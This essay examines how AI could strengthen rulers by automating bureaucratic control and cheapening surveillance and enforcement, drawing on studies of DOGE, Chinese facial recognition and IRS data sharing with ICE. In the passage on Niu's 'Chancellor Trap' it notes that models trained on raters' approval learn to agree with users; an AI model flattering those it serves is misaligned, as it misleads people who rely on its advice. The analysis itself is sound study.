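The White House would then build a model of what the president wants, using his speeches, executive orders and social media posts, and update it as he says more.

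Officials would then have to submit their work to this model, which would score each memo, agenda and recommendation by how well it matched the president's priorities. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most diligent president can follow only 20 or 30 major issues and has to leave the rest to subordinates. With the model, the president could have an "opinion" on wetland permits or organic food labels without having thought about them, because the model would infer one from what he has said about energy or farming.

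Finally, aides would occasionally show the president a small sample of the model's recent decisions and adjust the model if he disagreed.

Sampling would catch common errors much better than rare ones. Suppose the president reviews 50 decisions a week, which is a generous assumption. If the model gets his wishes wrong in 1% of cases, one week's sample has about a 40% chance of including a mistake, and four weeks of samples have about an 87% chance. If it gets them wrong in one case in 10,000, a year of samples has only a 23% chance of including a mistake, although a million decisions would contain about 100. The president would also have to trust whoever picked the sample, since an aide could leave out decisions they wanted to hide.

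In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded conversation about the lecture, the law professor Jack Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein whether the computers would replace officials or help the president to direct them. Rozenshtein expected both. The two affect the internal check differently. If the software makes the decision itself, no official is there to refuse. If an official has to clear her memo with the model, she can still give it to a journalist or refuse to write it, but she can no longer quietly do something else, because the software would flag the departure.

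AI is most likely to replace officials in decisions about individuals, such as benefit claims and immigration cases. Rozenshtein guesses that these decisions make up 99% of the executive branch's work by volume, though not by importance. He thinks it would already be fairly easy to score every asylum application and set the system to approve almost nobody or almost everybody, depending on who was president.

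Goldsmith doubted that anyone could model a president this well. He gave the example of a US military strike on a boat off Venezuela, after which President Trump said he would not have wanted the second strike, and asked whether a model could have told the commander that beforehand. Rozenshtein conceded that it might not, since a president's preferences can be unstable or may not exist until someone asks. He added that AI would help least with prominent decisions like this one, where senior people are already trying to work out what the president wants, and would matter more in remote offices where nobody is doing that.

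Rozenshtein's general reply was that a model only has to reflect the president's wishes better than the present chain of subordinates does. This low bar makes his argument more plausible but its conclusion more modest. When Goldsmith questioned whether the US government was competent enough to build such a system within three to five years, Rozenshtein agreed that it could not do so on the scale he had imagined. He claimed only that a president who was 10% more powerful would be a very big change. He was also willing to call AI the next step after the telegraph, which let Abraham Lincoln send orders to his generals from Washington. Faster messages did not stop General McClellan from feeling free to ignore those orders, but software that carries out orders itself would make such disobedience harder.

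### The evidence from DOGE

Rozenshtein presents the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) as a real example of the first step. In January 2025 the Trump administration sent federal employees the "Fork in the Road" email, which told them to accept new conditions or take a deferred resignation. By his account, DOGE used Meta's open model Llama 2 to sort the replies. A later email asked employees what they had accomplished that week, and DOGE used AI to assess whether their work was essential.

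He was less certain when he spoke to Goldsmith. He said he was relying on press reports, that DOGE's staff were feeding the weekly emails into the model or trying to, and that he did not know how far they had got. He described DOGE as largely "a sort of shambles".

Sorting the replies to a mass email is a small part of what the fifth mechanism requires, and everything beyond that is extrapolation. Rozenshtein reasons that if software can rate whether a job is essential, it can also rate loyalty, and that what works on the replies to one email would work on every message in the government. He may well be right about the technology, but he offers no evidence that DOGE rated anyone's loyalty, that the White House built a model of the president's preferences, or that any official had to clear a memo with such a model.

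Goldsmith was more interested in how DOGE organised power. A team close to the president entered an agency, extracted information and reported to the White House, which could then give orders without relying on the agency's description of its own work. People did most of this work, but automation would let a president do the same in many agencies at once.

### Changing the software instead of the staff

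*It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), written while DOGE was getting started, cites a Washington Post report that DOGE staff were running sensitive government data through AI programs to find spending to cut. An unnamed official who had been following the team told the newspaper that the ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines". The White House and DOGE did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim about their intentions rests on this one official's view.

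A new president can sign an order on his first day, but little happens until a great many people change how they work. Schneier and Sanders compare the civil service to ballast, because its size and continuity steady the government whatever one thinks of the people in it. To change its behaviour quickly, a president has to dismiss and replace tens of thousands of civil servants. If AI did their work, he could replace the system or rewrite its instructions. A new prompt might make a welfare programme favour a particular group, or lead a regulator to overlook a particular company.

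Redirecting a government would be much harder than redirecting a model, which can take a single system prompt, as in the tests for authoritarian views. US agencies run many separate systems under different contracts, and their staff would have to fit each change to laws and databases that had not changed. A president could act "at the press of a button", in the essay's words, only after someone had standardised all of this. A single office would be much easier to redirect, as in the café permit case.

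Schneier and Sanders accept that faster control could help a new government do what its voters asked for. The next government could reverse those changes just as fast. More would then depend on each election, and the losing side would have more to fear from handing over power.

### Whether less discretion means less arbitrary power

Caseworkers' discretion also harms people. The Dutch girl with the smaller grant lost money because of an official's opinion about sewing. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues that automation can make people freer by removing this kind of power. It starts from the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her choices at will, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master is unfree in this sense. Police officers who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" have a little of the same power,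 even when a fair vote produced the law. Software that applies a fixed rule has no will of its own, so people don't have to win its favour.

One objection is that the software carries out the will of whoever installed it. Sparks and Jayaram answer that people are still better off, because they can know a rule set in advance and plan their lives around it. They accept that this is not enough to make people free. For that, elected representatives or their delegates would have to put the system in place, citizens would have to be able to contest its decisions, and the system could use only factors that everyone could accept as relevant. In their view, a bank's loan software fails these conditions because it merely encodes the bankers' interests.

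One advantage of automation, according to Mökander and Schroeder, is that someone has to state a policy's aim explicitly before software can optimise it, and citizens can then argue about that aim.

All of this works well for the café permit, as long as the city publishes the 1.5-metre rule and doesn't change it, but it works badly for a model of the president's wishes. Such a model would bring the ruler's opinion into individual cases, which a fixed rule prevents, by estimating what he would want done about a particular permit or applicant. Nobody could plan around a model that aides adjusted every few weeks, and citizens couldn't tell from a published aim what it would do next. People would depend less on the moods of many minor officials and more on the preferences of one very powerful person, which is hardly an improvement by Sparks and Jayaram's own standard.

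An applicant who meets an unfair official can sometimes try another office or wait for someone else to take over. Under a central system, every office gives her the same answer. If the rule is unfair in a way that a court can recognise, one successful challenge could fix it for everybody, which a complaint about one official could not do. But if the rule is secret, or changes before the court hears the case, she loses the chance to try another official without gaining an effective way to challenge the rule.

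Sparks and Jayaram have their own doubt about automation, which concerns blame. People can resent a judge or a caseworker, who may feel that resentment and respond. They can criticise software but can't sensibly resent it, and its designer can often say that he did not foresee the case. Sparks and Jayaram suspect that being able to judge the people who judge us is part of living as equals, but they are not sure how much of this ability a society needs.

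### Elected leaders and unelected officials

Supporters of presidential control have a simpler objection, which is that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. Goldsmith raised this with Rozenshtein, saying that presidents as different as Thomas Jefferson and Franklin Roosevelt wanted to impose their will on officials. He did not see why anyone should call the result dictatorship if the president wins an election and the AI obeys the law.

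The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2020, when it wrote that only the president, along with the vice president, "is elected by the entire Nation". Rozenshtein thinks this is a poor argument for giving one person control of the executive branch. But if it is right, he reasons, a model that applies the president's preferences to millions of decisions would be about as democratic as government can get. He prefers the view that a balance between president, Congress and civil service better reflects the public's wishes. As a test, he suggests that people on either side imagine the same tool in the hands of the other party.

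The democratic argument for central control depends on the type of decision. People who voted for a president because of his energy policy have a real complaint if officials stall it. But a veteran's disability rating should depend on the law and her medical condition, whoever won the election. A president may legitimately change the general policy on how to read medical evidence, but he should not favor one claimant over another. If individual cases really are 99% of the executive branch's work by volume, central control would be easiest to automate where the democratic argument for it is weakest.

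A president's decision may also differ from a model's prediction of his view, because officials who discuss a proposal may find a fact that changes his mind, and a model of his past statements would not contain it. Goldsmith raised this, and Rozenshtein replied that he did not know whether governments would still need such discussion. Goldsmith suggested that a sensible president might train separate models on ministers whose judgement he trusted. That would bring back some expertise, and Rozenshtein thought it would also strengthen presidential control, since the president would have chosen the ministers.

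The same issue arises outside the United States, because every ruler has to work through subordinates who have their own ideas. Rozenshtein remarked that someone could write a version of his argument about China, Russia or North Korea. But the appeal to elections would not help in a country without competitive ones.

### A bureaucracy that nobody can dismiss

Some critics of the civil service fear the opposite, that automation will protect officials from elected leaders. A Washington Examiner article whose headline calls the federal bureaucracy "unfireable" agrees with President Trump that the bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to dismiss. It also notes that his own administration told all agencies in April 2025 to speed up their use of AI.

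Officials' habits could become entrenched in software without anyone planning it. When an agency sets up a new system, its existing staff usually decide what counts as a correct answer, and a model that learns from past decisions will tend to repeat them. A new minister can reassign an official who ignores him, but if that official's habits are in the software, the minister has to find someone who understands it, and that person may well work for the official. The US tax agency spent decades trying to replace the taxpayer records system it built in the 1960s, which suggests that software can outlast many governments.

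Old code that hardly anyone understands makes existing practice hard for anyone to change, including officials. Practice is much easier to change when a language model follows written instructions, because a newcomer can read and rewrite them. As agencies move from old code to language models, we should expect existing practice to become less entrenched and central control to grow, provided that the leader's people hold the passwords. If the technicians hold them, the opposite could happen.

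### The emperor and his secretaries

A leader who holds the passwords could still lose control of the decisions. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that power shifts to whoever filters a ruler's information and drafts his options. The ruler keeps the formal right to decide, but checking a polished draft against the original records takes far longer than approving it, so a busy ruler will usually approve. Eventually he may be signing decisions that were in effect made before they reached him.

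Niu draws on the long struggle between Chinese emperors and their ministers, and picks three episodes that each show a different kind of leverage.

In 207 BC Zhao Gao, chancellor to the second Qin emperor, presented a deer at court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him. According to the historian Sima Qian, some said nothing, some agreed that it was a horse and some said it was a deer, and Zhao later had the last group prosecuted. After that, the emperor was unlikely to hear anything Zhao did not want him to hear. Niu compares this to AI models that developers train on people's ratings of their answers. Raters often like agreement, so the models learn to agree. The comparison is rather loose, because Zhao's officials feared the chancellor, whereas the model flatters the ruler, who may then govern badly without anyone else having taken his power.

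After a great rebellion in the 750s, China's Tang emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers to send military orders faster than the regular civil service could. The eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, so they could influence his decisions without forging anything. If news of a famine reached him after he had approved a military campaign, for example, it could not affect that decision. Similarly, many AI systems now search a collection of documents, rank them by similarity to the question and summarise only the top few, so the reader doesn't see what the search left out.

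Under the Ming dynasty, the officials who drafted the emperor's replies gained leverage over his decisions. The Hongwu emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 so that he could rule directly, but this left him with more paperwork than one man could handle. The court came to rely on grand secretaries, who attached a slip with a suggested reply to each document for the emperor to approve in red ink. According to the dynasty's official history, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

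Like the Ming emperor, Rozenshtein's president would be removing the people between himself and the decisions, and he could end up depending on whoever prepared the drafts. Still, drafting gave officials only limited power, because an emperor who often approved their drafts could still turn on them. In 1548 the Jiajing emperor had Xia Yan, a former chief grand secretary, executed.

Unlike a secretary, software also has no relatives to enrich or rivals to harm. If it filters information badly, the leader loses some control, but perhaps nobody else gains it. A chief of staff, an agency or a contractor can gain control by choosing what the software retrieves and how it drafts. In Rozenshtein's scheme, the aides who choose the president's sample and adjust his model would be very well placed to do this.

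Niu suggests several signs that drafting software is in effect making officials' decisions. Auditors would find it harder to trace the evidence behind decisions, leaders would see fewer options, and staff who disagreed would have fewer ways to object. A high approval rate would not be proof, since a leader may approve 99% of drafts because they are what he wants. A better test would be to give officials drafts that recommend opposite outcomes in very similar cases. If they approved whichever draft they received, the software would in effect be deciding. An office could also keep a record of the documents its software found but left out, as Niu proposes, and check whether the software left out evidence against the recommendation more often than evidence for it.

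### Who has gained so far

Niu ran a small statistical test on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country improved its online public services, it was less likely to appear in a public database of AI failures the following year. A rise of 0.1 on the online services index, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of having any recorded incident. Niu suggests that digital administrations may absorb their failures before the public hears of them, but acknowledges that they may simply fail less. The main estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and a stricter version that is significant covers only six countries. Even a firm result would be about how visible failures are, not whether anyone had displaced a ruler.

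A larger study, Pieroni and Rossello Roig's *AI adoption in bureaucracies* (2026), used staffing records for US federal agencies from early 2019 to late 2024. It gave each occupation a fixed score for how much of its work AI could in principle do or assist, then averaged the scores across each agency's staff to measure the agency's exposure to AI. If half of an agency's staff had jobs scored 0.4 and half had jobs scored 1.2, its exposure would be 0.8. If the second group grew to 60% of staff, exposure would rise to 0.88, even if the agency had not bought any AI.

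In the study, a typical quarterly rise in exposure (one standard deviation, or about 0.07) coincided with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the share of routine staff, such as clerks and manual workers, and a rise of 1.5 points in the share of professional and technical staff. Pieroni and Rossello Roig interpret this as a shift in the mix of jobs rather than a loss of jobs, and do not claim that AI caused it.

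The result may be partly built into the measure. An agency's exposure rises only when its mix of jobs changes, and many of the jobs with high scores are professional ones, so hiring more professionals would raise both numbers. Pieroni and Rossello Roig got similar results with other measures of exposure, but those measures also track the mix of jobs.

The pattern resembles the move from street level to system level, with fewer clerks and more specialists, but it doesn't show whether the specialists answer to the president, to their agency or mostly to themselves. The records end just before DOGE began work and cover few of the years in which agencies have had capable language models.

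The most direct study of who gains power from government computing is *Computers and Politics* (1982), in which James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling and Kenneth Kraemer examined 42 American city governments. They considered four possibilities: computing would empower technical experts, empower managers, spread influence among many groups, or strengthen whoever was already dominant. The last fitted best. The people in charge, who might be the mayor in one city and an appointed manager in another, decided what to computerise and tended to choose what served them.

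This counts against the strongest version of Niu's argument, because the experts who ran the cities' computers controlled information that leaders needed, yet mostly did not displace them. But the computers of the 1970s produced bills and reports. They could not draft a mayor's options or decide a resident's case, so experts had fewer ways to influence decisions than they would now. If the old finding holds for AI, the effect of AI will depend heavily on how power is already distributed within a government. A leader who already dominates the state would be well placed to tighten his control, while in a country with several strong centres of power, each might buy its own system.

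## Surveillance and the cost of enforcing the law

The number of officials limits how much a government can watch and enforce, however firmly its leader controls them. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and some 180,000 informants in a country of roughly 16 million, or about one watcher for every 60 people. Hardly any state has spent so heavily on surveillance, yet Stasi officers still monitored only a fraction of the country's letters and phone calls. Most governments have far fewer people for this work and many ordinary laws to enforce as well. Their police and prosecutors ignore most offences and pursue the ones that seem serious or easy to prove.

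This shortage has protected both dissidents and tax cheats. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists the friction of a large bureaucracy as a historical limit on government power, separate from officials' willingness to refuse orders. Even a completely obedient police force has a limited number of working hours. The argument's third premise is that AI removes much of this limit.

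### From a record to a penalty

Suppose a government wants to find everyone who has overstayed a visa. It has to collect arrival and departure records, link them to records of where people live now, work out who has really overstayed, and then act on what it finds. AI lowers the cost of these four steps by very different amounts.

Collecting data became cheap mainly because people started to carry phones, pay by card and live among cameras. AI can also turn hours of street video into a timestamped list of faces and number plates. Rozenshtein cites Clearview AI, a company that serves US federal and state police and has a facial-recognition database of more than 60 billion images.

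Linking databases often needs no AI, because ordinary software can join two files that share an identity number. Language models help when names are misspelled or formats clash, but the main obstacles have been laws that keep databases apart and agencies' reluctance to share their data. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform reportedly links identity cards to people's physical characteristics and continuously checks for behaviour that officials regard as a sign of instability. Officials reportedly sometimes intervene based on uncertain probabilities.

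AI cuts the cost of analysis most. A keyword search could always find messages containing the word "march", but somebody had to read them to see whether they meant a protest or the month. A language model can do this for every message. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* points out that state surveillance systems already include several abilities of widely available chatbots, such as sorting texts by subject, judging their tone and picking out names. Rozenshtein gives the example of Project Maven, a US military system for analysing video, with which 20 people do work that once took 2,000.

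The cost of enforcement depends on the penalty. Software can issue a fine or freeze a permit for almost nothing, and Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law*, notes that many countries already automate speeding fines from the photograph to the letter. Arrests still need officers, and police often turn off number-plate readers because they produce more alerts than officers can follow up. A government can sometimes avoid the need to catch offenders by making an offence impossible, which Custers calls *technoregulation*. For example, a drone's software can prevent it from flying near an airport.

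A state that automates the first three steps but still has to arrest people therefore knows about far more offences than it can punish, so someone has to choose which ones to pursue.

### A budget of $10 million

Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, 1 million rent out a room without declaring the income. It costs the tax agency $200 to find a case, check it and send a penalty, so a budget of $10 million covers 50,000 cases, or 5% of violations. If software cuts the cost to $2 per case, the agency can handle all 1 million cases with $2 million of its existing budget, without the legislature changing the law or approving more money.

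The software will make mistakes, however. Suppose 1 million people in a population of 100 million break a law, and the software catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 990,000 violators and, from the other 99 million people, 990,000 who are innocent. Half the penalty letters would go to people who did nothing wrong, even though the software is "99% accurate".

The agency could have an official check each case before the letter goes out. At $50 a check, checking all 1.98 million would cost $99 million. The $10 million budget would cover 200,000 checks, and if the agency took the cases in random order, about 100,000 of them would be real violations. That would raise enforcement from 5% to 10%, a big improvement for a tax agency but far from total enforcement. To reach everyone on this budget, the agency would have to skip the check.

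How many of the flags are wrong depends heavily on how common the offence is. With the same software and the same population:

| People breaking the rule | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 29.7 million | 700,000 | 98% |
| 1 million | 990,000 | 990,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | about 1 million | 0.1% |

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) uses the point in the last row to challenge the idea of an all-seeing police state. It argues that active dissidents are so rare that any system searching a whole population for them will overwhelm the police with false alarms. A ruler can require stronger evidence before the system flags anyone, but it will then miss more real dissidents. More data will not remove this trade-off, because people who know what the system looks for change their slang, leave their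 phones at home or move to private chats. Local officials also adjust the figures to please their superiors, so the system is trained on bad data.

Some systems have error rates far below 1%. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its cameras compared more than 3 million faces with lists of wanted people and gave ten false alerts. At that rate, scanning 100 million people once would wrongly flag about 300. These figures are the police's own and don't include wanted people the cameras missed. Matching a face to a photograph is also much easier than predicting who will cause trouble. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming a suspect's identity, but say it is far less reliable at picking "risky" strangers out of millions.

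Their argument is somewhat reassuring for a dissident the police have never heard of, but much less so for a known critic or an ordinary person who breaks a common rule and leaves a clear record of it.

### When nearly everyone can be charged

Legislators usually set penalties assuming that the authorities will catch few offenders and go after the worst. If the fine for the undeclared room is $1,000 and the agency catches 5% of violators, a violation costs the offender $50 on average. If the agency catches everyone, the average rises to $1,000, and total fines rise from $50 million to $1 billion. The legislature would have to cut the fine to $50 to keep the average cost the same, and it may never do so. Rozenshtein makes this point about the US Congress, which wrote harsh penalties into laws expecting prosecutors to let minor cases go.

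US courts have mostly refused to review decisions not to prosecute, reasoning that agencies have to ration scarce resources. Rozenshtein argues that if software ends this scarcity, a president could claim that his constitutional duty to see the laws "faithfully executed" allows or even requires him to enforce all of them to the limit. He imagines a president who has a single system identify every visa overstay and send immigration officers millions of instructions.

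A government that can detect every offence can choose which ones to punish, and this may be more dangerous than punishing them all. Suppose there are 50 minor rules, and in any year a person has a 5% chance of breaking each one, independently of the others. She has a 92% chance of breaking at least one. If the government keeps a record of everybody's violations, it can look up almost any critic and find a genuine offence. The US attorney general Robert Jackson warned in 1940 about prosecutors who choose a man first and then search the law books for something to charge him with.

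Governments could always afford to investigate a few critics. At $200 a case, investigating 500 leading critics costs $100,000. Cheaper enforcement matters more for the next 500,000 people, who went to one march or signed one petition. Investigating them costs $100 million at $200 a case, but $1 million at $2 a case. Forethought expects cheap data processing to allow the prosecution of political enemies "on an unprecedented scale". It gives no example of a government that has done this with AI, so for now the claim is based on the change in cost.

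### Is uniform enforcement fairer?

Enforcing a law against everybody is arguably fairer than letting police and prosecutors decide whom to spare, because officers have often been harder on some groups than on others for the same offence. Rozenshtein, who worries about total enforcement, admits that software might satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection better than people do if it treated identical violations the same way, and that it might also be more accurate.

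This reply seems right for a speed camera, because the rule is clear, the camera measures the speed of every car, and the fine is modest. But other rules need more judgement. Econlib's *Fewer Rules, Better People* explains that Barry Lam's book of the same name distinguishes two kinds of official discretion, one over whether to enforce a law and the other over whether the law applies to a case at all. Uniform enforcement ends only the first kind. Someone or something must still decide whether a visitor who left two days late because of a cancelled flight has broken the visa rules.

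The government also has more complete records on some people than on others, even when the same rule applies to all of them. Oei and Ring (2019), in *Falling Short in the Data Age*, warn that growing stores of data may reduce the leeway to break rules much more for some groups than for others. For example, employers report wages to the tax agency, but customers who pay a plumber in cash do not report those payments. If the agency penalised every violation it could see, it would penalise employees for nearly all of their violations and the plumber for few of his.

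A government that promises to charge every violator can later keep the database and charge only the people it chooses. In principle, complete records would help those people, because a US defendant who claims selective prosecution generally has to show that the government spared similar people. A list of 1 million violators, with penalties only for members of one party, would be strong evidence of this. But the government holds the list, so the defence would work only if courts could order the government to hand it over.

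Scholars also disagree about what total enforcement would do to bad laws. Oei and Ring note that patchy enforcement lets these laws survive, since hardly anyone suffers enough to demand repeal. Custers thinks that societies find out which rules have become unfair partly because people break them, and that perfect enforcement would remove these signals. Both can be right, depending on the method of enforcement. Fining every offender would anger many voters and lead to many appeals, whereas software that makes the offense impossible produces no defendants, so no court has to consider whether the rule is just.

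*AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (Penney and Schneier, 2023) describes a possible system in which a government sends each person constant instructions on how to obey the law and records any they ignore as evidence against them. People could still disobey and go to court, but they would have to challenge an instruction that nobody could explain.

*Imagining Perfect Surveillance*, a law-review essay about a fictional device that reports virtually every crime, doubts that the device would improve the law but suggests that legislators might take over choices that prosecutors now make. That would help guard against concentrated power, since a legislature needs many votes to act. But the legislature would have to rewrite its old penalties, and a ruler who benefits when everyone is breaking some law has a strong reason to block the changes. Oei and Ring propose redesigning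 laws for a world with more data, while also limiting what governments collect and keeping some databases separate.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best-known test of whether surveillance AI strengthens a government is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which used data from 2013 to 2020, before modern language models. The study combined news records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China with nearly 3 million government contracts, and identified 28,023 contracts in which police and other security bodies bought from companies that make facial recognition.

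"AI-tocracy" found that local police in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the figures typically vary), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It is harder to tell whether the technology worked. Police buy the most facial recognition where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make it seem to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, local weather such as thunder affected whether unrest also broke out in a given place. They predicted unrest from the weather alone, then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

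Each extra standard deviation of police AI cut the effect of unrest-prone weather on unrest by about a quarter, and AI bought together with cameras cut it by about half. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services made no clear difference, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect richer or better-run cities. Police who bought more of the technology also hired fewer people the following year, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. That fits the argument's second premise, because a government would need patrol officers to confront a crowd.

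The exact figure of a quarter is uncertain. Two of the four versions of that estimate pass the usual test of statistical significance, and two narrowly miss it. Only about 25% of the recorded episodes were protests, while the rest were demands and threats, such as calls for a boycott. The weather was close to random, but the police's purchases were not, so something else these police forces did could explain part of the effect. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not believe China's stability rests mainly on AI.

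*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, studied the same question with much finer data. Its researchers used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared their positions with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where there were many cameras. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total, and Beraja and colleagues had also found no effect from them. In the most closely watched spots, however, cameras reduced protest within about 200 metres, though some of it appeared to move a few hundred metres away.

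The newer paper's explanation is that people avoid a camera they can see, but facial recognition lets police identify organisers and stop them before a crowd forms. If so, most of the effect comes from analysing the images. The city-level result is still a correlation, and so far this work has appeared only as a conference paper.

### What surveillance did not prevent

China's covid health codes show how few people it can take to restrict movement with an automated system. Each person had a green, yellow or red code on their phone, and its color could determine whether they were allowed to travel or enter a building. In 2022, when customers of failing rural banks in Henan province tried to travel there to protest, local officials turned their codes red. Authorities in Zhengzhou later punished five officials for doing this. Because guards and ticket gates all over the city already turned away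 people with red codes, nobody had to persuade hundreds of police officers to block the roads.

But the trick became a national scandal. Anastasopoulos and Lian count it among the grievances behind the protests that spread across several cities in November 2022. Weeks later the government dropped most of its covid controls, although it detained some of the protesters. A system that can discourage a small local protest may be of little use when many people are angry about the same thing at once.

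After protests began in Iran in 2022, the government installed cameras that used AI to detect women who broke the compulsory dress code. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, women kept defying the code, and the cameras did not prevent the enormous protests of January 2026. The government survived by having armed men fire on the crowds, so it still depended on people who were willing to shoot. The death toll may have passed 30,000.

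Surveillance can also silence people without anyone reading what they say. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a November 2023 experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where the government had once told citizens to install software that could decrypt their internet traffic. Before asking about politics, Karpa reminded some participants that the government might be able to see what they did online. The reminder cut the share of sensitive questions they answered by 3.3 percentage points. The drop was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among others. Promising people that encryption protected their answers had no detectable effect.

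Three points is a small effect, but it came from a few lines of text in a country where most people already assumed the state was watching. The effect was also mainly among better-informed people, who would be the most likely to organise opposition. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this kind of fear a bluff because it depends on people believing the system detects more than it does. They expect the fear to weaken each time people see the system fail.

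### Tax records and deportation

The best-documented recent case of linked databases is from the United States and seems to have involved no AI. In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to give taxpayers' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. ICE asked for the last known addresses of 1.28 million people. The IRS sent 47,289, or just under 4%, before a judge stopped the sharing.

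After the abuses of the Nixon years, Congress barred the IRS from sharing tax records except under strict conditions. An agency investigating a crime has to supply the person's address and explain why it needs the information. The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* reports that the IRS's procedure accepted any five-digit or nine-digit number in the address field, whether or not it was a real postcode. MundoNow's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026) reports that the IRS even processed requests that gave the address as "unknown address" or "not provided", and that ICE named the same contact person for all 1.28 million people in its requests.

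In September 2026 a federal appeals court kept in place a block on the IRS sharing taxpayer data with ICE. The judges objected that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". They called it "likely contrary to law" and warned that officials who wilfully disclose such records face civil and criminal penalties, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. The ruling was on a temporary order, and the case is not over. The government argued that the block hampers law enforcement, and the Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, said it would keep using every legal tool it has to find people with final deportation orders.

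Another panel of the same court had sided with the government in a separate case in February. FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE* reports that the panel held that the law allows the IRS to disclose an address in reply to a valid request. The two rulings are largely compatible because the judges decided different questions. The February judges decided what the IRS may share, and declined to say whether the agreement itself was lawful. The September judges decided that this procedure did not check whether requests were valid. An agency that checked each request properly could still share addresses, but it would need many more staff to do so for 1.28 million people, so the law in effect still requires the labor that enforcement took before automation.

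The internal check worked only in part. The acting head of the IRS resigned over the agreement, but the agency sent the addresses anyway. In the Nixon years, one commissioner could block the use of a list of names by locking it in his safe, but this transfer only required staff to run a matching program. The courts then stopped the transfers, but they could not undo the disclosure of the 47,289 addresses ICE had already received.

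There is less evidence of how AI is used for surveillance in other countries. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users appeared to be in China and had asked ChatGPT for help with a tool for monitoring protests on social media. The users claimed that the tool sent its findings to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI named the operation "Peer Review", and *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* cites it as a sign of how people close to a state might use language models. OpenAI could see what the users asked for, but that does not prove that the tool worked or that any official used it. The same paper mentions reports that the Israeli army has used facial recognition at checkpoints and on drone footage in Gaza.

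### Faces in public places

The European Union has some of the strictest rules on identifying people in public. Since February 2025, its AI Act has barred police from using AI to identify people in real time in public places by their faces or other bodily features. Police may still do so to find missing people and victims of trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. A member state must first pass its own law allowing these uses, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each one. In an emergency, police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. The act also bans companies and governments from building face databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview did.

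The act classes searching recorded footage later as high-risk and requires safeguards instead of banning it, but those requirements do not yet apply. The act does not cover national security.

Hungary tested this distinction within weeks. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended one, with fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Attending a banned march is not among the serious crimes on the EU's list. Civil liberties groups argued that police could match faces quickly enough for it to count as real-time identification, which would make it illegal. The EU's ban would not clearly apply if police compared photographs a week later, but people would have the same reason to stay at home.

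More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police later said they would take no action against those who had attended. Hungary passed the law, but there is no proof that it used facial recognition to punish the crowd. The size of the crowd probably influenced the police decision more than the limits of the technology did. Fining 100,000 people would have done the government serious political harm, even though it would have been cheap to administer.

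The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, has set a limit that also covers non-EU countries. In 2019, police used facial recognition to trace Nikolay Glukhin after he held a one-man protest on the Moscow metro. The court ruled in 2023 that this violated his right to privacy because Russia had no strict legal safeguards. Russia had already left the court's jurisdiction, so Glukhin gained little in practice, but the ruling is a precedent for the countries that remain.

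### Buying data instead of asking a judge

American law regulates how the government obtains information more than how it uses it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. But many apps also record their users' locations and sell the data to data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal records. Several federal agencies have bought this data without a warrant, arguing that the purchase is not a search because anyone can buy the data.

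An older statute leaves a similar gap. It bars phone and internet companies from giving customers' records directly to the government without legal process, but lets them give many of those records to private buyers, who may then sell them to the government. Campaigners call this the data broker loophole. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 that would have required a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. The Homeland Security inspector general found in 2023 that ICE and two other agencies had used purchased location data without completing the privacy reviews required by law.

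Location records from millions of phones used to be of limited value, because analysts had to know which phone they were looking for. With AI, an agency could ask which phones spent the night near a particular mosque and the next day at a protest, and who probably owns them. Judges wrote many of the existing rules assuming that collecting the data was the intrusive step.

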